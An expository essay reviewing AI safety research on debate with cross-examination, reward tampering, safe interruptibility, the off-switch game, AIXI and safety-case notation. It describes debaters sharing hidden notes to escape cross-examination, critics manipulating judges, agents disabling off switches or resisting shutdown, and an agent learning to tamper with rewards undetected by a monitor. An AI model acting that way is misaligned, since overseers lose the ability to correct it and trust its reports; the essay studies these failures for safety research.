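The need for exact statements caused trouble as soon as people tried the method. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which human experts argued about physics puzzles under tight length limits. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the displacement of the iceberg" could include the air or leave it out, and a dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings to answer each objection. The honest debater often didn't have enough space to explain the switch to the judge.

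Their remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has seen the debate only up to the moment of the statement, so it can't adjust its answer to later objections. Let $s$ be the debate up to the statement, $u$ the question, $c$ everything that happens afterwards and $a$ the copy's answer. The method then requires

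$$P(a \mid s, u, c) = P(a \mid s, u).$$

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The state of such a computation can be too large to describe to the judge, so the honest debater has to establish its details by questioning copies.

### One debate, with and without a shared note

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes from 1 to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports the claim by saying that there are three primes between 1 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Bob can challenge either count or the addition, and Alice has a defence ready for each. The judge will examine only the part that Bob chooses.

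| Bob challenges | Alice's defence | Where 5 has to belong |
|---|---|---|
| The first count | 2, 3 and 5 are prime | The first range |
| The second count | 5 and 7 are prime | The second range |
| The addition | 3 + 2 = 5, with no overlap | Only one of the ranges |

Each defence works on its own, but no single reading supports all three.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved just after the statement, which range contains 5. If it says "only the first", it contradicts Alice's defence of the second count. "Only the second" contradicts the defence of the first count, and "both" contradicts the defence of the addition. If the copies always give the same answer, Bob, who runs on the same model and can predict it, chooses the challenge it contradicts. Alice does best if the copies answer at random, giving each answer a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues suggest letting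 a debater ask about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. The chance that ten separate copies all happen to fit Alice's defence is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.017,$$

so Bob catches the contradiction about 98% of the time.

Alice can avoid being caught if she and the saved copies share a note that neither Bob nor the judge can see. If Bob challenges the second count, Alice writes "5 is only in the second range" in the note. Every copy reads it before answering, and all ten say "only the second". If Bob challenges the first count instead, all ten say "only the first". Either way, Alice's meaning appears to the judge to have been clear from the start. The chance of catching the contradiction falls from 98% to zero, and asking more questions doesn't help.

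### What a clean copy requires

With an ordinary transformer with fixed weights, the operator can make a clean copy from either the text up to the statement or the cached vectors for that text. In a text diffusion model that is still revising its draft, the vectors for early words may already depend on later words, so the operator would have to start again from the saved text.

Even with the right text, the reset fails if the copy shares a memory or cache with the live debater, or if the weights have changed since the statement. If the debaters are agents with tools, a file on a shared disk serves the same purpose as the note. Any of these can arise without anyone intending to create a private channel.

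Notes between partners need not be a problem if the opponent can read them. For debates between people, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, in which one member leaves the room and later answers questions about a statement after reading the debate only up to that statement. Debaters may write notes for their partners, but the opponent sees them too. The opponent's access matters because the argument for NEXP assumes that the honest debater can predict how the other side's copies will answer. A note that the opponent can't read undermines that assumption, even if the debater wrote it before the statement.

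The original work says that the copies may not communicate, so the need for isolation isn't hidden by the omission test. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) likewise defines cross-examination in terms of independent copies that do not communicate. A developer can get such copies by removing earlier messages from the model's context, but only if the context holds everything the model remembers. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up to the original work, Barnes and Christiano remark that one can save a copy of a machine-learning model but not of a person. That was a reasonable assumption for the language models of 2020, but saving a copy of an agent with a memory and a file system means saving those too.

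The summary "debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP" leaves out the premise of saved copies. The name "cross-examination" can also mislead, because *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses it for a method that doesn't require saved copies. In that method, one debater carries out a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. It is the main tool in the paper's proof that a judge can decide roughly all of PSPACE with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

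### Arguments too large to search

Even perfectly isolated copies can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater builds a false argument so large that neither side can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the challenged claim in the same way. Each split halves the chance that the claim being challenged still contains a particular flaw, so after 20 splits the chance is about one in a million.

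Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater's copies can all answer consistently even though none of them can find the factor. A judge might learn to distrust this kind of argument. But Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and found them hard to tell from honest arguments that were also long and depended on every step.

The debate theorem avoids the problem only by assuming optimal play. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, a much smaller class where a debater can write out the whole argument and a randomised procedure can check it. This is a limit on computation, so inspecting the debaters' memory would not reveal it, whereas engineers can find and remove a shared note in a particular system.

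Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept the restriction and have the debaters write out the full argument. They prove that a judge then needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The debaters have to do more work, because they can no longer skip the parts that nobody disputes.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job to recover those savings. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns rewards for predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

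Suppose Alice splits the factoring claim into $q$ ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a $1/q$ chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only $1/q$, and Alice no longer gains much from an obfuscated argument.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims at once. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts, a property called stability. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that the errors may be linked in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

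$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. For example, if two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If the wrong studies are chosen at random, each supporting study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. A proof with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$, because the conclusion always fails if one randomly chosen step is wrong, although each step is wrong only 10% of the time.

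The theorem has two halves. If the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. And for any prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the average reward below

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one.

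Both quantities shrink quickly as arguments become deeper or less stable. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as $\rho^d$. With five levels, that is 1,024 debates for the drug example and 100,000 for the ten-step proof, ignoring constant factors. The estimator's work also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

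The upper limit on the prover's reward doesn't require stability. If no stable argument exists, the prover loses and the method gives no useful answer, but a false answer doesn't earn a high reward. By the dependence test, the safety half of the theorem doesn't depend on stability, although the theorem's usefulness does. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that three of the co-authors found. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits how often each subclaim can be wrong overall. The error could be discovered because the original premise was stated precisely enough to check whether it supported the theorem.

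Isolation matters for safety. In the last round, the judge examines a small piece of the underlying argument, which Alice has to supply "with no other debate context". The proof uses this rule to conclude that all the pieces Alice might supply belong to one consistent argument. If a memory let Alice see which path the debate had taken, Alice could supply a different piece for each path. The proof would then no longer establish the upper limit on the reward, and developers might wrongly take a high reward as evidence of correct answers. The protocol also requires trusted randomness to sample answers from Bob's probabilities, so a developer has to check where the random numbers come from.

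### A safety case sketch based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how such a theorem could support a safety case. They imagine an AI company that uses a model to do AI research inside an offline datacentre. The model works for, say, 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. Their argument has four main claims:

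1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues list four requirements for the argument. Developers need evidence that the model is not holding back good strategies during training, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence. The debate protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, which relies on the stability premise. Human judgements must be accurate enough, and a few mistakes must do little damage in the setting where the model is used. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

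Buhl and colleagues also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail. One is that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, as Alice did with the two ranges. They say that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope that future protocols will combine the two.

Another defeater is that copies of the model might not be isolated from each other. The fourth claim holds only if each 12-hour run is isolated, because otherwise small acts of sabotage could add up across runs. Buhl and colleagues mention that the model might interfere with the reset. They also suggest that runs might coordinate without exchanging information, which wiping a disk would not prevent, because the same system could reach the same plan each time.

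The sketch does not state that the copies must also be isolated within a single debate. It calls for a proof that the protocol works, and that proof would have its own conditions, including the rule about debate context in the last round. Buhl and colleagues published the sketch before the protocol appeared, so they could hardly have listed these conditions. But a company that filled in the sketch today could cite the theorem, show that it resets the datacentre every 12 hours, and never check what the debaters share between resets. The model may use the datacentre's resources freely while it works. If the debates about its actions run on the same machines, an assessor would need to know whether the debaters can read its files.

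A similar gap affects the final check, in which the company accepts a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If five debates are independent, it has a one in 100,000 chance of passing all of them. But if the 10% is the chance that the paper hits a blind spot shared by every copy, its chance of passing all five is still 10%. Isolating the copies stops them from exchanging notes and messages, but they have the same weights and can still share blind spots.

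### Experiments in 2026

In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind) reported a training experiment in which one model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a language model acted as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off above that peak, which closed about 45% of the gap to training with the correct answers. This supports the idea that an opponent makes a judge's rewards more reliable, at least in mathematics.

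The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and talking of catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments until the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this limit may also exclude some substantial criticism. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win, and that two already misaligned models could easily collude.

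Other results are less encouraging. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that judges did as well with a solution and one opening criticism as with further rounds of rebuttal. This matters because the debate theorem gets its power from many rounds, but the result is weak evidence about debaters who must oppose each other, since the critic was free to agree with the solution. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that even a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate may convey.

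DeepMind's experiment did not involve questioning saved copies, so it doesn't test whether copies can be kept isolated. However, the full paper, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), includes a prompt that lets a debater think in text hidden from the opponent and the judge. If developers add cross-examination to this design, they will have to decide how much of the hidden text to give a saved copy. The copy can receive the thinking that led to the statement being questioned, but nothing later, because later thinking would reveal what the opponent had challenged.

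## Reward channels, off switches and the boundary of the agent

A debate between copies needs a boundary that no private note can cross. Older theorems about controlling idealised AI agents that learn from rewards also need a boundary, between the agent and the world it acts on. Each theorem puts the off switch, the source of the rewards and the agent's own program on a particular side of it, but in a real machine any of them may be on the other side.

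### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Because of these interruptions, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

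Their remedy is to override the agent's behaviour instead of changing its surroundings. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. When someone presses the button, the agent temporarily follows another policy, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving":

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

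Here $I(s)$ is 1 if someone has pressed the button, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the press takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, even as $\theta_t$ rises to 1, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

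$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, which may be the one the button forced on it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the situations that lead to them.

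Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with a world of two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and get a reward of 0.9, or move to the second and get 1. There it can get another 1, but an interruption would force it to take an action that gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. Once interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns to move. To do the same, Sarsa only needs to update its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action that the interruption forced.

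The proof assumes that the interruption happens inside the agent. Orseau and Armstrong stress that $\theta_t$ and $I$ describe how the agent responds to a signal, not how likely a person is to send one. The person in the warehouse instead picked the robot up. This changes where the robot ends up regardless of the action it chose, so it is part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to stay indoors too. To get the guarantee, the designers would have to make the robot drive itself inside on command.

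The theorem also assumes that the button sometimes fails, because an agent that people always stop at the same point might never explore what lies beyond it. For example, the theorem holds if the button works with probability $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits to a situation. After 100 visits, one press in ten still has no effect, and after 10,000 visits, one in a hundred. Designers can choose a smaller failure rate, but the theorem doesn't cover a button that works every time from the start. Occasional failures may be tolerable for a robot in the rain, but it would be odd to design an emergency stop that way.

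The theorem for Q-learning also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. A world in which the agent can permanently destroy the button breaks this condition, because the agent can't then return to a state with a working button. Orseau and Armstrong drop the condition for an ideal agent that no computer could run. The guarantee for this agent is weaker, since it compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up, which may be after an irreversible mistake.

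*Safely Interruptible Agents* leaves open whether its result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. Developers now train language models with later versions of those methods, so we can conclude little about today's agents from the theorem. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that the usual division of learning methods into "on-policy" and "off-policy" does not reliably predict how an agent responds to such modification. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of what it actually does, while Q-learning is off-policy. But one generalised version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, another on-policy method, do not. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the safe interruptibility framework to several agents, each with its own interruption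 button.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

Safe interruptibility is about what an agent learns from interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a robot that plans ahead would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

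Suppose that the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, the value is

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e.$$

Waiting is better than acting whenever $e$ is below 0.4. If the person never errs, waiting is worth 6, because the robot goes ahead only when the plan is good. The general theorem is that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the plan is good.

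The gain from waiting depends on the robot's doubt. If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability $p \geq 1/2$, waiting is better only when the person's error rate $e$ is below $1-p$, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At $p = 0.99$, an error rate of 2% is already too high. A robot with no doubt defers only to someone who never errs, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn that designers can't simply make the robot more doubtful, because too much doubt makes it bad at choosing plans to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and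 human errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### What the arithmetic assumes about the switch

The expression $6 - 10e$ describes a switch that always works. If a press fails with probability $f$ and the robot then carries on, waiting is worth

$$(1-f)(6-10e) + 2f.$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$, that is 3.5, which is still more than 2. The robot would wait for a decision even though half of all presses did nothing, so a robot's deference is no evidence that its switch works.

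Waiting must also carry no penalty. At $e = 0.1$, a delay that reduces the payoff by more than 3 makes acting at once the better choice. The person must be able to see what the plan involves, a premise that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes. The person must also be the robot's only source of information about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last premise an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. If the other source is wrong 5% of the time and the person 10%, disabling the switch is worth 5.5 and waiting is worth 5.

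*Human Control* (2023) states such conditions explicitly for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by watching them act. It gives four conditions for a robot to shut down properly, including that the robot controls whether it shuts down, that it knows what the person has observed, and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that the robot might not value learning and, even if it does, might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

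### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a series of small games in which a programming error makes that uncertainty incorrect. The person has a hidden preference $x$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52x$, which is 2 if $x = 0$ and −50 if $x = 1$. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it believe that the risky action is worth $2 + 52x$.

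The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of $x$, so nothing the person says about $x$ can change its choice. That choice causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The remaining 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative and the game isn't worth playing, whatever instructions the person gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as more advice about $x$ and ignores it.

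Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the command. The person can now order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one anyway, shut it down before it does harm. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if a route avoids the point where the person can give the command, the faulty robot takes it, and the result is again a loss of 50.

Two attempts to remove that incentive fail. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gains nothing. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the robot expected from continuing, its behavior depends on small side effects. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, but avoids it if doing so brings a slight gain, perhaps from using the switch's parts for something else.

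Carey also considers a robot that follows orders for a trial period and then acts for itself only if its model predicted the orders well. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it can predict every order perfectly, and the robot passes the trial and then takes the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Carey chose the payoffs to make the point, and they do not show how often real systems contain such errors. With a sign error in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the original game would be worth playing on average. But the faulty robots would still ignore the shutdown command, and people need the switch when something else has gone wrong. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and proposes a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system.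 The robot must also have no incentive to remove or damage the module, even if the robot's goals are wrong. A sign error is a mistake in specifying the goal, but the architecture determines whether a separate module can overrule the part that contains the mistake.

### Rewards that an agent can reach

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds to the shutdown problem an action that lets an agent rewire its own rewards. Once the agent uses it, every later reward is a constant more than twice the largest normal reward. After shutdown, every reward is zero. An agent that maximises one stream of rewards therefore has a strong reason to resist shutdown, and the paper proves that no single reward function can avoid this in every such environment. It proposes separate reward functions in a strict order of priority, with safety first. This works only if the agent can't tamper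 with the ordering.

Standard theory leaves out the rewiring action by assuming that the reward the agent receives is always the reward its designers intended. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. In practice, a reward passes through sensors, software and people's judgement, and an agent may be able to influence all of them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats even the reward function as an object in the world that an agent could replace.

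To drop the assumption, Kumar and colleagues distinguish the feedback a supervisor gives from the feedback the agent observes. In state $s$, the agent asks about an action $k$, called the query, and the supervisor gives feedback $d$. The agent sees

$$\tilde d = c(s', k, d),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $c$ is a corruption function that describes everything that can happen to the feedback on the way. Standard theory is the special case in which $\tilde d$ always equals $d$.

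REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind in which an agent can corrupt its feedback by moving objects. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the simulator moves one block to record each new value. The agent can also pick up the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An agent trained in the standard way ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

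### Separating the question from the action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the training in two ways. First, the supervisor rates how good an action is, including its long-term effects, and the agent maximises that rating one step at a time, so it has no reason to spend several steps setting up a chance to tamper. Second, at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

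For example, suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 100 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, tampering earns 100 and working earns 1. With separate draws, the extra 100 is equally likely whether the question is about working or tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the average ratings are 51 for working and 50 for tampering, so training still favours working.

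The proof generalises this. It assumes that corruption adds some amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the state of the world but not on the question. The average update for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr],$$

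where $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval and $\nabla$ gives the direction that makes the queried action more likely. The last factor averages to zero for any policy, so the corruption drops out. The split into two separate averages is possible only because the agent draws the query independently of the action it performs.

An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the agent's average true score.

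| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with rewards stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

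The agent with secure rewards had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, matched that rate and nearly matched that agent's score. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Without decoupling, approval-trained agents mostly gathered apples but grabbed a block if they happened to pass one.

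Relying on a monitor during training is risky because the agent can learn to evade it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues think their premise about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the rating only for questions about that same action, for example if an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded is good. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 100 only to ratings of tampering. Once the agent tampers more than 1% of the time, tampering gets the better average rating, and training makes it more common. Uesato and colleagues suggest the method might still work if such actions are rare enough at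 the start. It did work in REALab, where the blocks do not strictly satisfy the premise.

The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects. In the experiments, that supervisor was a neural network trained with secure rewards, which nobody would have for a real task. *MONA* (2025) uses the same combination of short-sighted learning and far-sighted approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested it in a small grid world where an agent could block a camera and score twice. Standard training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and approval from a perfect supervisor reduced this to zero. But the paper describes how the method turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning if supervisors base their approval closely on results.

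Feedback is harder to secure when an agent can edit its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their harness (also called the scaffold). Later versions inherit any edit that falsifies a measurement, so the errors can build up.

### The wall around AIXI

The most general of these idealised agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. At step $k$, AIXI chooses the action

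$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over every program $q$ that produces the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when a universal computer $U$ runs it with the agent's actions as input. Each program is a theory of the world. Its weight halves with each extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$, so a theory that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to step $m$, assuming it will also choose well later.

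AIXI is optimal on average over all computable worlds, weighted in this way. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this optimality depends entirely on the starting weights, and that AIXI may not explore enough to learn the best behaviour. The structural premise is that AIXI is outside the world, which is a program that takes in its actions and returns only observations and rewards. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI acts as though nothing in its environment could overwrite its policy. The formula does not represent an operator who edits the agent's code, or an agent that damages its own hardware.

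The optimality result fails once the world contains something like AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is too, and no program in the sum describes it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that any analysis that assumes the true world is among the agent's theories no longer applies.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that most theories of rational action assume the same separation between an agent and its environment. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, which also contains her off switch and the source of her rewards. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and change herself,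 and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes difficult for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It searches for proofs of what each choice would earn, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

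Demski and Garrabrant admit that they tilted the example by making $10 the default. Nobody has built an agent like this, so the example shows a gap in the theory rather than a fault in current systems. Researchers have begun to fill that gap. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* analyses a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, with both positive and negative results. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent simulated by its environment, so the agent is always smaller than its world.

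### Which premises engineers can make true

Every theorem simplifies, and a simplification is harmless if its premises are written down and engineers can build a system that meets them. Safe interruptibility does well by this standard. "Safely Interruptible Agents" states that the interruption is part of the agent, and engineers can meet that premise by putting the override in the software that carries out the agent's actions and requiring a digitally signed command. Carey's shutdown module could be small enough to verify formally, as was done for the seL4 microkernel.

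Engineers can sometimes make feedback secure as well. Kumar and colleagues note that most simulated environments keep the rewards separate from anything the agent can affect, and that robots often work away from the computers that calculate their rewards. They treat this separation as a computer security problem. Training only on data collected beforehand also limits tampering, although they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. Feedback is hardest to isolate when the task involves its source, as it does for an assistant that talks to the person who rates it.

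Other premises are harder to engineer. Carey argues that a robot would need correct uncertainty about everything that could matter, which would take extreme foresight. Designers can measure how often a supervisor makes mistakes, but the guarantee in the off-switch game holds only if that rate stays below the robot's uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot learns. No engineer can build a computer larger than the world it runs in. AIXI is useful as an upper limit on what any agent could achieve, but its optimality can't support a claim that a particular machine will stay under control.

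## What published safety cases say about architecture

Anyone who claims that a machine is safe has to specify the machine and the conditions under which the claim holds. Safety engineers have notations for recording these conditions, and a reviewer can use the same notations to look for missing ones.

The simplest format for a safety case is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is data that supports it, and an argument is the step from evidence to a claim, or from several small claims to a larger one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use this format to expand part of a template from Britain's AI Security Institute for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In their invented example, a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model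 offline. Three smaller claims support this. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, the developer then revises its safety case, and the developer takes the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The times add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends. Barrett and colleagues include this condition in the case as a side-claim, so a reviewer can ask whether it is realistic.

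Another side-claim is that a rehearsal of the shutdown represents real conditions. But the shutdown also works only if the developer controls every copy of the model, which is normally true if the model runs on the company's own servers but false if anyone can download the weights. The example leaves out this premise, although its authors were taking care to write premises down. They don't present it as a strong argument, and nobody has relied on it.

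Feakins and colleagues mention another common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, which draws the case as a diagram. It has separate symbols for conditions.

| Symbol | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | A monitor catches nearly every attempt at sabotage by the agent |
| Strategy | How smaller goals support a larger one | Treat each of the agent's tools separately |
| Solution | Evidence | Results of 3,000 test runs |
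| Context | What the claim is about | Build 14 of the model, which runs each layer once per token |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true without proving it | Only written text carries a plan from one session to the next |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | The agent can do no damage without its tools |

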